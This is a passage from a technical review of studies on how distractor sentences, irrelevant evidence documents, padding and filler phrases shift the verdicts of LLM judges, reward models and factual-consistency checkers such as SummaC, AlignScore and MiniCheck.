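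The other judges' scores on facts varied more. GPT-4o lost 11 points in psychology when the sentence named the right answer, and the three non-reasoning judges each lost between 5 and 8 points in history. DeepSeek-R1-70b's scores changed by as much as 9 points, but six of its eight factual results rose, including some where the sentence named the right answer and some where it named a wrong one. There is no obvious reason why a sentence about hiking would make a model better at maths, so much of this is probably random variation.

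Accuracy on the unedited questions also varies a lot between experiments. DeepSeek-R1 scored 95% on unedited chemistry questions in the distraction experiment, but 76% in the same paper's experiment on majority opinion. GPT-4o scored 30% in the first and 53% in the second. Wang and colleagues list only one chemistry set of 100 questions, so these gaps of about 20 points seem to come from differences between runs, and they are larger than any effect of the distractor on the factual sets. GPT-4o's robustness rate in chemistry was also only 0.42 with the right answer named, although its accuracy fell by 4 points. A judge that gets 30% on ten-option questions is probably guessing often, and guesses change from run to run. The distraction tables don't include a rerun without the distractor, which would show how many of the changes came from guessing.

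### Choosing an option and checking an answer

The factual results come from a multiple-choice task, which differs from checking a written answer. With ten options and exactly one right, a judge can work out the answer itself and look for it in the list. The sentence about hiking isn't part of any option. A judge checking "Alexander Fleming, in 1928. Fleming came from Scotland." has no list of alternatives, and it must decide whether the sentence about Scotland counts toward the verdict, since that sentence is part of the text it has to grade.

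The number of options also matters. A judge that avoids the named answer in a pair has only one other choice, so naming the wrong answer pushes it to the right one. Avoiding one wrong option out of nine has much less effect. Some of the apparent steadiness on facts could therefore come from the number of options.

Of the study's datasets, Truthy-DPO comes closest to testing factual judgments of free-form answers, because its labels reflect factual accuracy and its answers are ordinary text. The average on this set fell by 6 points or rose by 4, depending on which answer the sentence named. These shifts resemble those on the other preference sets more than those on MMLU-Pro, where the average never moved by more than 3 points. This suggests that the small effects on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to written answers, although Truthy-DPO is only one set of 100 pairs and the judges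 were still choosing between two responses.

Wang and colleagues also tried a distractor that names neither answer, inserting the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses in the preference sets. The DeepSeek models, including the non-reasoning V3, became more likely to prefer the second response. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models treat whatever follows such a phrase as a considered conclusion, since their training data usually puts long reasoning before the final answer. If they are right, an irrelevant phrase could affect a verdict because of where it is placed.

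### Comparing two answers or scoring one

Many of these tests have the judge choose between answers, but factuality evaluators often score one answer at a time. Tripathi and colleagues found that style edits flipped about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of separate scores. The gap was similar for all three edits, which made answers more assertive, more flattering, or both denser and longer. The judges were two Llama models and two Qwen models.

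These figures come from MT-Bench, where the response that the judge had originally ranked lower was rewritten. The averages for the three edits ranged from 34.9% to 35.5% for comparisons and from 9.0% to 9.7% for separate scores. Larger judges did not consistently switch less often. In comparisons, the 70-billion-parameter Llama switched more often than the 3-billion one (38% against 33%), while the larger Qwen switched less often than the smaller one (32% against 38%).

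These were judgments of general quality, in which tone may legitimately matter. In the experiment on formatting instructions, the judge was prompted to assess only whether a response followed the instructions, to ignore length and to be as objective as possible. Both responses in a pair followed all the instructions, so the correct verdict was a tie. When the judges scored the two responses separately, they gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but when they compared the responses, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases.

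The tendency to avoid ties probably explains part of the gap. When two responses are equally good, a judge that still picks a winner can only choose based on style. Two answers are often equally good on factual questions too, for example when both credit Fleming in 1928. A distractor would probably affect a comparison of two such answers more than it would affect their separate scores, but Tripathi and colleagues didn't test factual correctness.

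### When the score ought to react

The danger with a false distractor is that the evaluator does not react to it. This matters for systems that delete doubtful claims before the user sees an answer. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied one such method, conformal factuality filtering, on models that answer using a reference text.

The filter splits an answer into claims, scores each one for factuality, deletes those at or below a threshold and joins the rest into a new answer. The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of questions for which the developer knows which claims in the answers are factual. For each calibration question, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would leave only factual claims. The final threshold, τ, is set high enough to cover a chosen share of these. With 100 calibration questions and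 a permitted error rate α of 15%, it is the 86th lowest of the 100 thresholds. The method then guarantees that

$$P(\text{every claim scoring above } \tau \text{ is factual}) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

In this example, at least 85% of filtered answers should contain no false claims. The guarantee holds even if the scores are inaccurate, as long as the new questions and answers resemble the calibration set.

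Suppose the calibration answers contain only obvious errors with low scores, so the threshold is 0.6. If a new answer includes "Fleming came from Wales" and the scorer gives that claim 0.8, the filter keeps it. The threshold would have been higher if the calibration answers had contained plausible errors like this one. A true distractor can't break the guarantee in this way, because keeping "Fleming came from Scotland" doesn't add a false claim.

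Chen, Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee was not robust to distractors, or to other differences between the calibration data and the data in use. Their tests included free-form answers, covering biographies, mathematics and questions from Natural Questions. A developer could add distractors to the calibration set, but this would probably raise the threshold, and the filter would then delete more true claims. Even without this change, the filter often left answers empty or nearly empty at high levels of factuality. An empty answer counts as factual because it contains no false claims.

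### Irrelevant documents around the right source

Adding irrelevant documents to the evidence is a fact-preserving edit. If an article on penicillin supports the date 1928, it still does after ten other articles are added, provided that none of them is relevant to the date. The edit tests whether the judge can still find the relevant passage.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested this with RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from retrieved passages, with errors marked by human annotators. In one case, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the model replied that it couldn't tell from the passages, although one of them gave a price range per square foot. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs, but flagged the error when it was also given the passages.

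The distractor test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive model, to judge 250 answers with marked errors and 50 without any. It judged them first with no evidence, then with the true source, then with the true source among 2, 5 or 10 irrelevant documents.

| Evidence given to the judge | Share of marked errors found |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| True source | 92.3% |
| True source and 2 irrelevant documents | 90.3% |
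| True source and 5 irrelevant documents | 88.7% |
| True source and 10 irrelevant documents | 87.3% |

Ten irrelevant documents lowered the judge's score by 5 points, or about 19 of the 384 marked errors. Kumar and colleagues had predicted that the documents would eliminate at least half the benefit of having the source, but about 85% of the benefit remained.

Another of their experiments also suggests that irrelevant text isn't a serious problem in itself. For 166 answers to questions, they gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. Removing the other 89% didn't reduce false complaints, as it should have if that text had been confusing the judge. False complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, and the share of errors found dropped slightly, from 92.7% to 90.8%. When the judge got all of the source except the closest sentences,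 false complaints nearly tripled.

Length may still be a problem. On a set of summaries of long documents, the judge did barely better with the document than without it. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items it flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, was 0.700 with the document and 0.689 without it, where 0.5 is chance. Kumar and colleagues think the judge couldn't make use of a source that long. Ten irrelevant documents might therefore do more harm if each were much longer.

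The figures for errors found depend on how the researchers matched the judge's complaints to the marked errors. A small language model did this matching, and no person checked its results. On a larger sample of 400 answers, the judge found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it by this method. By a stricter method, based on the text the judge quoted, it found 95% and 92%, so the source no longer appeared to help. However, the stricter method gives credit for quoting the faulty passage even if the complaint is about something else. The two methods disagreed much less when the judge had the source. The losses from irrelevant documents are therefore less doubtful than the gain over having no evidence, because they come from comparing conditions that all include the source.

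Kumar and colleagues also combined three runs of the judge and counted every complaint from any run. This gave the judge three chances to find each error. With a single run, the number of errors found might fall more when the source is harder to find. They tested stronger judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, with and without the source, but not with irrelevant documents added.

The researchers wrote down 83 specific predictions before running their experiments. The predictions were in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't verify when they were written. Of the 81 predictions tested, 32 met the thresholds the researchers had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions from their theory, which treats a judge as a control mechanism like a thermostat, failed. The researchers acknowledge this and base their recommendations on the measurements.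 These failures are less worrying for a reader interested in distractors, because the measured losses don't depend on the theory.

### The wrong document

Replacing the source did much more damage than diluting it. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the source for a different item, from the same type of task and of the same length. False complaints rose to 20.9 per error-free answer, from 12.4 with no evidence at all. With the true source the figure was 7.5. (The figure of 12.4 comes from 100 error-free answers and the 20.9 from 50. All three are high partly because the researchers pooled three runs.)

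Replacing the source with a wrong document, unlike adding a distractor, changes which claims the source supports. An article on bridges doesn't mention Fleming, so a judge checking the penicillin answer against it should mark the answer unsupported. Kumar and colleagues counted such verdicts as wrong because the annotators had worked from the original source. The rise to 20.9 therefore shows how the verdicts change when a search returns the wrong document, but not necessarily that the judge misread the document it had.

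The judge also found more of the marked errors when given the wrong document (76%) than when given none (61%). Kumar and colleagues had expected almost no change, and their summary of recommendations says that the wrong document brought no increase in errors found, which contradicts their own figures. They explain the rise by saying that a judge that complains about more of the text will hit more of the errors by luck. This is a good reason to report false complaints alongside the share of errors found, since that share alone would make the wrong document look helpful.

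Models that answer questions showed a similar pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45% of questions correctly with no supporting text, 95% with the right text and 20% with text meant for another question. Adding three irrelevant documents to the right text made little difference.

False complaints can do further damage if another model acts on them. In an experiment on following instructions, models revised their responses after reading complaints from a judge that had seen only the response. They fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 they had previously met. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331, and the rest were side effects of other changes. The requirements covered formatting and similar matters, not facts, and the judge had been given no information about the task rather than the wrong information. On factual questions, feedback from a judge without the source lowered accuracy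 by 3.7 points, but telling the model to revise its answer without any feedback lowered it by 3.0, so it's unclear whether the complaints themselves did harm.

### A correct text that misleads

The most damaging addition to the true source was an accurate text on the right subject. Using FRANK, a collection of news summaries, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge each article along with a good summary of it written by a person. The judge then wrongly flagged 70% of the correct sentences in the summaries it was checking, up from 31% with the article alone. It also found more of the errors, 93% instead of 84%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618. Two further runs gave almost the same result.

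This probably happens because a summary leaves things out. Suppose an article says that Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 and worked at St Mary's Hospital, and the human summary mentions only the discovery. A sentence about the hospital would be true and supported by the article, but missing from the human summary. Kumar and colleagues think the judge relied on comparing the two short texts, which is easier, and treated whatever was missing from the human summary as an error, but they didn't measure this directly.

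The same kind of text helped on questions with a single correct answer. In a set of 500 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, giving the judge the right answer along with the supporting text raised its balanced accuracy by about 5 points. A reference answer can therefore distract the judge when it is only one of many acceptable answers, but not when it settles the question, as "Alexander Fleming, 1928" does.

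The question itself sometimes had a similar effect. Without evidence, the judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when the prompt included the question and 20% when it didn't. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to guess its own answer and use that as a reference. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the question may not explain the whole difference.

### A checker that is harder to distract

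Kumar and colleagues also ran the distractor test on a second evaluator, which does not use a generative language model. It uses a small entailment model to score how each claim relates to the sentences in the source, and arranges the scores in a graph. It reports an error when, for example, the graph shows a conflict between a source sentence and a claim.

Adding five irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors this entailment graph found by 1.3 percentage points. In comparing the two methods, Kumar and colleagues report a drop of 5.1 points for the language-model judge, although their other figures for five documents imply 3.6. Either way, the graph's drop was less than half as large, as they had predicted. One plausible reason is that an irrelevant sentence affects the graph only if the entailment model wrongly classifies it as supporting or contradicting a claim, whereas a language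 model reads all the documents together.

The graph also did well without distractors. On 390 RAGTruth answers, it found 92.7% of the errors and raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, while the language-model judge found 91.5% and raised 7.5. The entailment model needed the graph to do this, since it found only 64% of the errors when it compared claims and source sentences directly. Chen, Chen and colleagues also report that small entailment models matched or beat language models at scoring claims for their filter, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

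However, the graph fails when an answer paraphrases its source. On 200 pairs of summaries, it flagged 96% of those with errors and 92% of those without. An evaluator that flags nearly every summary will still flag the ones with errors however many irrelevant documents surround the source, so its resistance to distractors would be of little use for summaries.

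## Longer wording in answers judged as a whole

Unlike a distractor, padding adds no new information to an answer, but it can still change a judge's verdict. Some judges favour the longer version of an answer and others the shorter one, and which they favour can depend on the prompt. Most of this evidence comes from asking judges which of two answers is better. There is much less evidence that length makes judges misjudge facts, and the clearest case involves reward models scoring maths answers.

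### How padding could change a verdict

If a judge rejects "Alexander Fleming, in 1938" but accepts a padded version with the same wrong date, it may have learned that longer answers are usually better. Or it may treat repetition as evidence, so that three sentences giving the date as 1938 make it more confident, as though three sources agreed. A judge that forms one overall impression might also overlook a wrong date among five sentences that correctly credit Fleming.

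Only the first of these explanations has direct experimental support. The other two are conjectures, and none of the experiments described below isolates either of them.

A tester could separate the three explanations by padding the false answer to the same length in two ways. One version would restate the wrong date, and the other would restate the correct name. If the judge responds only to length, both versions should raise its acceptance rate equally. If it treats repetition as support, it should more often accept the version that restates the date. If the padding dilutes the error, it should more often accept the version that restates the name. With the usual expansion prompt, a model lengthens the whole answer, so the results can't distinguish these explanations.

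### Length as a learned signal

A reward model is an evaluator that developers train on examples of better and worse responses, and it gives each response a single score. It could easily learn from those examples to favour longer responses.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. For each problem, they collected a correct answer and an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). A language model then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model chooses correctly if it scores the correct answer higher than the incorrect one, and it should do so equally often whether the correct answer is the original or expanded version.

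Length affected all five models. An older one, built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was much longer. Padding can't have improved the model's maths, so it was presumably favouring longer answers. It might also have favoured long wrong answers, but the test didn't include any.

Several newer models had the opposite problem and became more likely to prefer a short wrong answer when the correct one was lengthened. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think such efforts can overcorrect. They also found a direction in the models' internal activations that separates verbose correct answers from concise ones. Removing it reduced the bias, which suggests the models were using length itself in their scores.

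These mistakes concern correctness, unlike most published results on length. However, the longer answers were not pure padding, because the prompt for them asked for more explanation. Reward models also don't take instructions, so a judge prompted to consider only correctness might behave differently.

### Early tests of prompted judges

In the repetitive-list test by Zheng and colleagues, a judge failed if it preferred the version of an answer that had a reworded copy of its list added to the front. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so they could recognise equal answers in principle. The test only counts preferences for the longer answer, so a judge strongly biased against longer answers would pass. The judges were also assessing general quality rather than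 factual correctness.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found a similar tendency in GPT-4-Turbo as a judge of debates. Debaters were told to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and their ratings rose with the word count, although the shorter arguments were more truthful. A 300-word argument can make more points than a 100-word one, so this didn't test padding either.

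The CALM benchmark, by Ye and colleagues, came closer to testing factual judgment. For its verbosity test, they used the only one of their three datasets that they call fact-related. It draws on the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MATH and the science benchmark ScienceQA. GPT-4-Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer to each question, then lengthened the worse one. The judge compared the two answers before and after this change. Ye and colleagues also repeated the original comparisons with the unedited answers.

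| Judge | Same verdict on a plain rerun | Same verdict after lengthening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 99.0% | 91.5% |
| ChatGPT | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| GLM-4 | 97.0% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | 99.4% | 88.4% |

The reruns changed very few verdicts, so chance explains little of the drop after lengthening. Lengthening changed 2% to 12% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Another edit to the same dataset, which rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, changed 20% to 35%.

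The questions have right answers, but the judges were choosing the better response, and the worse response was not necessarily wrong. Ye and colleagues describe the worse response as having complete reasoning but lower overall quality, so a changed verdict doesn't always mean that the judge accepted a false answer. Ye and colleagues also suggest that the quality differences in this dataset were large enough to limit the effect of any bias. Padding might change more verdicts when the two answers are closer in quality.

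Ye and colleagues lengthened answers by different amounts and found that verdicts became less stable as the answers got longer. Some judges penalised very wordy answers, while others favoured them more.

### Expansions and truncations

A judge may prefer a longer answer because of its length or because it is more complete. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tried to separate these causes with two kinds of pair. In 50 expansion pairs, one response is a longer version of the other that is supposed to add no new facts. The shorter responses average 64 words and the longer ones 178. In 25 truncation pairs, a program cut a full answer of about 485 words to about 182, stopping at the end of a sentence, so the longer response does contain more information.

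A judge that always picks the longer response will choose both the expansion and the full answer. One that favors completeness will also choose the full answer but should not favor the expansion. A judge that favors brevity will choose the shorter response in both cases. The two tests are informative only together, because a judge could choose the full answer for either its length or its completeness.

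Soumik measures bias on the expansion pairs as

$$b = P(\text{prefers the longer}) - P(\text{prefers the shorter}).$$

A judge that always declares a tie scores 0, and one that always picks the longer response scores +1. Accuracy on the truncation pairs is the share in which the judge chooses the full answer.

| Judge | Expansion bias | Net choices for the longer response, out of 50 | Truncation accuracy |
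|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +22 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +12 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −2 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −6 | 1.00 |

Three judges favoured the longer response in the expansion pairs, but length alone probably doesn't explain their choices. The longer response is about 2.8 times as long as the shorter one in the expansion pairs and 2.7 times in the truncation pairs, so a judge that responded only to relative length should choose it about equally often in both. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias of +0.40 means it chose the longer response in at most 70% of the expansion pairs, whereas it chose the full answer in all 25 truncation pairs. It therefore seems to have responded to the missing content, while still having some preference for length.

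Soumik concludes that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are more sensitive to quality. Their truncation results do rule out a simple preference for brevity, but their scores on the expansion pairs are too close to zero to show much. If Claude never declared a tie, −0.12 would mean that it chose the shorter response 28 times and the longer one 22 times. A judge with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the split would be 31 to 19, which would happen by chance about one time in eight. (The evidence would be stronger if many of the verdicts were ties.)

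The direction of the bias also depended on the prompt, so a preference for short or long answers is not a fixed property of a model. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, GPT-4o's bias rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06.

A more serious problem is that in 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so the original counted as the longer response. If the shorter version had lost content, a judge assessing completeness would be right to choose the original, but the formula would count that choice as verbosity bias.

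In a padding test, a judge's preference for formatting could also look like a preference for length if the rewriting model adds headings or bullet points while lengthening an answer. Soumik separately compared markdown with plain prose containing the same content. On factual questions, all five judges preferred markdown, with biases from +0.40 to +1.00.

The expansion and truncation results concern general quality rather than factuality specifically. Only 10 of the 50 expansion questions ask for facts, and the rest cover mathematics, coding, creative writing and following instructions. Truncated answers are incomplete rather than false, and recognising that something is missing differs from noticing an error. The judges are also dated, since Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025.

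### Disagreement over the size of the effect

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no verbosity bias in 21 judges, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6. The highest score was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 judges scored below 0.005. These scores come from MT-Bench, where the judges compare general quality. They use a different measure of length differences, so 0.010 isn't directly comparable to Soumik's +0.44. The paper warns against generalising beyond its one prompt and one measure.

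*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) did find an effect when it added redundant but fluent text to one of two candidates judged by Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr models. With an ordinary prompt, 4% to 11% of outcomes moved toward the side favoured by the padding. The explanations changed more, with 30% to 55% using language that matched the cue from the padding, and their wording shifted even when the verdict stayed the same. A tester who reads only the explanations could therefore overestimate how many verdicts changed. These figures measure which candidate the judges favoured, not whether they became worse at recognising facts.

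### Repeated sentences in four languages

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, padded answers by repeating sentences from them instead of having a model reword them. The judge, a compressed version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared each reference answer with its padded copy in both orders, in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili.

According to the paper, the number of repeated sentences depends on a severity setting, s:

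$$\text{sentences added} = \lceil s(0.5 + s) \rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. KC used severities of 0.3 and 0.6, which give 0.24 and 0.66 before rounding. Both round up to 1, so if the code follows the printed formula, the two settings add the same amount of padding. In that case, the results can't show whether more repetition has a larger effect.

The judge made 40 judgments in each language, covering ten reference answers at two severities and in two orders. It preferred the padded copy in 3 judgments in English (7.5%), 7 in Arabic (17.5%), 7 in Swahili (17.5%) and 10 in Hindi (25%). KC concludes that padding misleads the judge more in Hindi than in English. But the difference is only seven judgments, and the 40 judgments in each language come from just ten texts. The judge was also unreliable. Across all of KC's edits, it gave the same verdict in both orders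 for only 63% of the English items and 48% of the Swahili ones.

KC also combines several measurements into an overall reliability score, which multiplies the judge's basic score by penalties for different biases. The factor for verbosity is

$$1 - 0.7\max(0,\ 2v - 1),$$

where v is the share of judgments that favour the padded copy. This only lowers the score if v is above 0.5. The highest value was 0.25, so the factor was 1 in every language and padding had no effect through this penalty. KC's finding that the judge was least reliable in Swahili therefore doesn't show that it was especially sensitive to padding there.

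The unpadded answer is always the correct choice in this test, because KC treats unnecessary repetition as lowering quality. The results therefore concern general quality, not factual correctness.

### What reference graders are told to accept

A grader with a reference answer has less need to rely on impressions. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions, it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 judgments with the ordinary prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. A reference answer might reduce the effect of length for the same reason.

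Some graders have explicit instructions about extra wording. The prompt in *Cortex* treats repetition as an error. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, it lists "Malia and Sasha" repeated four times as an incorrect answer. A grader that follows this rule will reject a repetitive answer even if every fact in it is right. The rule is a deliberate choice about format, but it means the resulting score doesn't measure factual accuracy alone.

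SimpleQA's grading rules allow hedging and guessing in an otherwise correct answer, as do those in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) and *LiveNewsBench* (2026). "I think it was Alexander Fleming, in 1928" should therefore pass. The grader prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* has a broader instruction to ignore all linguistic cues.

The rules differ more when an answer lists several candidates. Suppose an answer to the penicillin question is "Alexander Fleming or Howard Florey, in 1928." *Cortex* would presumably reject it, since it marks "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as incorrect. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* might accept it, because it accepts any answer that "covers" the correct one. The grader in *The Future of Facts* (2026) first looks for a definitive final answer and then compares that with the reference. The first step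 should remove most padding, but the grader may find no definitive answer in a list of candidates.

A grader may not follow these instructions. An instruction to ignore hedging may have to counteract a bias like the one Fein and colleagues found in reward models. When a correct answer began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at choosing it over an incorrect answer fell by an average of 22.6%. The test covered general knowledge as well as mathematics. But the reward models had neither a reference answer nor an instruction to ignore hedging, so the drop could be much smaller for a reference grader.

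### How reference graders perform

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) provide the best factual evidence on reference graders in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. They graded 998 answers that five older question-answering systems gave to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. People then checked the facts in 400 of these answers without seeing the references, and classed 384 as correct or incorrect.

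The graders included exact string matching and containment, which only requires the reference to appear somewhere in the answer. Three judges built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also compared answers with the references. Feng and colleagues' own grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches a reference and otherwise uses facts retrieved from Wikipedia. The table shows the average errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

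| Grader | Credit given to incorrect answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| Three reference-based judges | 0.027 to 0.071 | 0.161 to 0.198 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

Exact match rejected about 82% of the correct answers, while containment rejected about 28%. The difference comes from answers that include a reference answer along with other words, which containment accepts and exact match rejects. However, containment can also accept a wrong answer that mentions the reference answer.

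The language-model judges were also more likely to reject correct answers than to accept incorrect ones, but this isn't evidence that length misled them. Among 624 answers used to develop FactForm, a judge that marked answers only as right or wrong accepted 5 incorrect answers and rejected 66 correct ones. Most of the 66 rejections came from incomplete lists of reference answers. If a list omits a valid name for a person, the judge may reject an answer that uses it, whatever the answer's length.

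FactForm has a specific rule for lists of candidates. It gives them a score of 0.25, compared with 1 for an answer that matches the reference. This makes up 90% of the final score, and the other 10% is the judge's estimate, h, of the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. A list of candidates therefore scores

$$0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1h,$$

which is between 0.225 and 0.325. FactForm also multiplies the main score by 0.25 if the answer makes a false statement about the thing the question asked. A false aside such as "Fleming came from Wales" shouldn't trigger this penalty, since the question was about who discovered penicillin and when.

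Feng and colleagues didn't lengthen any answers, and they note that long-form answers remain untested. When the three reference-based judges graded the same answers twice, their scores differed by an average of 0.016 to 0.021. A padding test could use these differences as a baseline.

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked models 3,000 factual questions one at a time, then combined the questions into 600 longer queries that each asked for five related facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each fact against its reference. Its verdicts agreed with a human annotator's on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones.

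This is encouraging, because when the grader checks one fact in a long answer, the other four are extra material. But the models had instructions to include only the information requested, so the answers contained little deliberate padding. The short and long answers were also separate responses, and models make more mistakes in long ones, so the two agreement rates come from different mixes of right and wrong answers. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Obaid ul Islam and colleagues graded the same answer with and without padding, so the effect of padding on a reference grader's verdict is still unknown.

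## Content-free sentences in summaries checked against a source

In tests on models from 2024 and earlier, adding a stock phrase like "The document discusses" to a summary raised several consistency checkers' scores about as much as correcting a real error did. This is partly because these checkers score each sentence separately and then average the scores.

### From sentences to a score

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes a checker of the same name that is simple enough to follow by hand. It splits the document and the summary into sentences. An entailment model then estimates the probability that each document sentence implies each summary sentence. The simpler version of SummaC keeps only the highest probability for each summary sentence and averages these to score the summary.

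In their example, the three sentences of a summary score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The third is an error, and the summary's overall score is 0.67. Laban and colleagues note that deleting the third sentence would raise the score to 0.985. Adding a sentence can raise it too. If the error stays and a fourth sentence scores 0.99, the average becomes 0.75. In general, if a summary has n sentences with an average score of s̄, adding a sentence that scores f changes the average by

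$$\frac{f - \bar{s}}{n + 1}.$$

Adding a sentence raises a summary's score whenever that sentence scores above the current average, so the score can rise most for short, bad summaries. If a summary is a single false sentence that scores 0, adding one sentence can raise its score to almost 0.5.

Splitting the text solved a problem with checking the whole summary at once. Given the full document and the full summary, the same kind of entailment model assigned a probability of 0.91 that the document implied the summary, even though the summary contained an error.

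Later checkers kept the averaging. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, explain how AlignScore works. It cuts the document into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or pieces of words), scores each summary sentence against each chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages them. Its developers trained it on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of language task. UniEval, from *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022), puts a yes-or-no question about consistency to a language model and calculates

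$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

For consistency, it also averages this over the sentences.

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small model that predicts whether a document supports a sentence. A sentence normally counts as supported if its score exceeds 0.5. On a benchmark of ten datasets, the largest version had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore, and it cost about 400 times less to run than GPT-4. MiniCheck scores one sentence at a time, so scoring a whole summary requires combining the results. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses a larger MiniCheck model and takes the share of sentences that the document supports. Under that rule, if a summary has one supported sentence and one unsupported sentence, adding a filler sentence that the model marks as supported raises its score from 1/2 to 2/3.

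### Why filler might pass

Filler raises a summary's average score only if it scores well by itself. A checker could reasonably give "The document discusses" a low score, since the phrase states nothing that a document could support.

The checkers' training data may explain why they don't penalize filler. Zhong and colleagues made inconsistent summaries to train UniEval by taking good ones and swapping names, editing numbers, replacing words with their opposites or cutting parts of sentences. Much of MiniCheck's synthetic training data pairs a claim with a document from which a necessary sentence is missing. In most of these examples, the unsupported text contains a specific detail that the document lacks or contradicts. Filler contains no such detail, so a model trained this way might accept it by default. This is a conjecture, since neither paper tested filler.

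There is better evidence that AlignScore is sensitive to the surface form of a text. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi found that it gave 0.98 to a true claim that the Blue Ridge Mountains are typically 2,000 ft high, but only 0.02 after they removed the comma from "2,000". A claim about Napoleon's wife still scored 0.97 after they misspelled Marie Louise as "Mari Louze".

### Six metrics on easy and hard summaries

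Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six evaluators. Five were trained checkers: SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and QuestEval, which generates and answers questions. SummaC-Conv is a version of SummaC that uses all the probabilities for a summary sentence, not only the highest, but still averages over sentences. The sixth was GPT-4o-mini, prompted to score a summary's consistency with the source.

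They first asked how much of the task a program could do without understanding the text. They trained a small neural network to predict human verdicts from surface features, such as how many word pairs and names the summary shares with the source, how many of its words are not in the source, and how much shorter it is. They then ran the network on other summaries and sorted them by difficulty. A summary was easy if the network predicted the human verdict correctly with high confidence, hard if the network was wrong and its confidence was not especially low, and medium otherwise.

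All six evaluators did best on the easy summaries and much worse on the hard ones. The performance of QuestEval and SummaC-Conv declined sharply, while that of UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini declined less. Ramprasad and Wallace suggest that the evaluators may rely on the same superficial cues as the network.

The drop has other possible causes. If a person mislabelled a summary, a correct prediction by the network would count as an error, so the hard group probably contains many of the mislabelled summaries, which would lower every evaluator's results there. The network also learned mainly from summaries by older models but sorted mostly summaries by newer ones. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the next two, which change a summary and compare its scores before and after.

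### Corrections and harmless rewrites

For the second experiment, Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries that people had marked as inconsistent with their source and then corrected with as few changes as possible. The corrections serve as a control that fixes errors instead of adding them, so a sound evaluator should score the corrected version higher.

Ramprasad and Wallace compared the effects of these corrections with the effects of rewrites meant to leave the facts unchanged. A GPT-4 model reordered sentences, paraphrased, simplified, shortened, swapped in synonyms, used a less varied vocabulary or rephrased statements using negation. It also made an edit that added the source sentence least relevant to the summary. Ramprasad and Wallace spot-checked the results.

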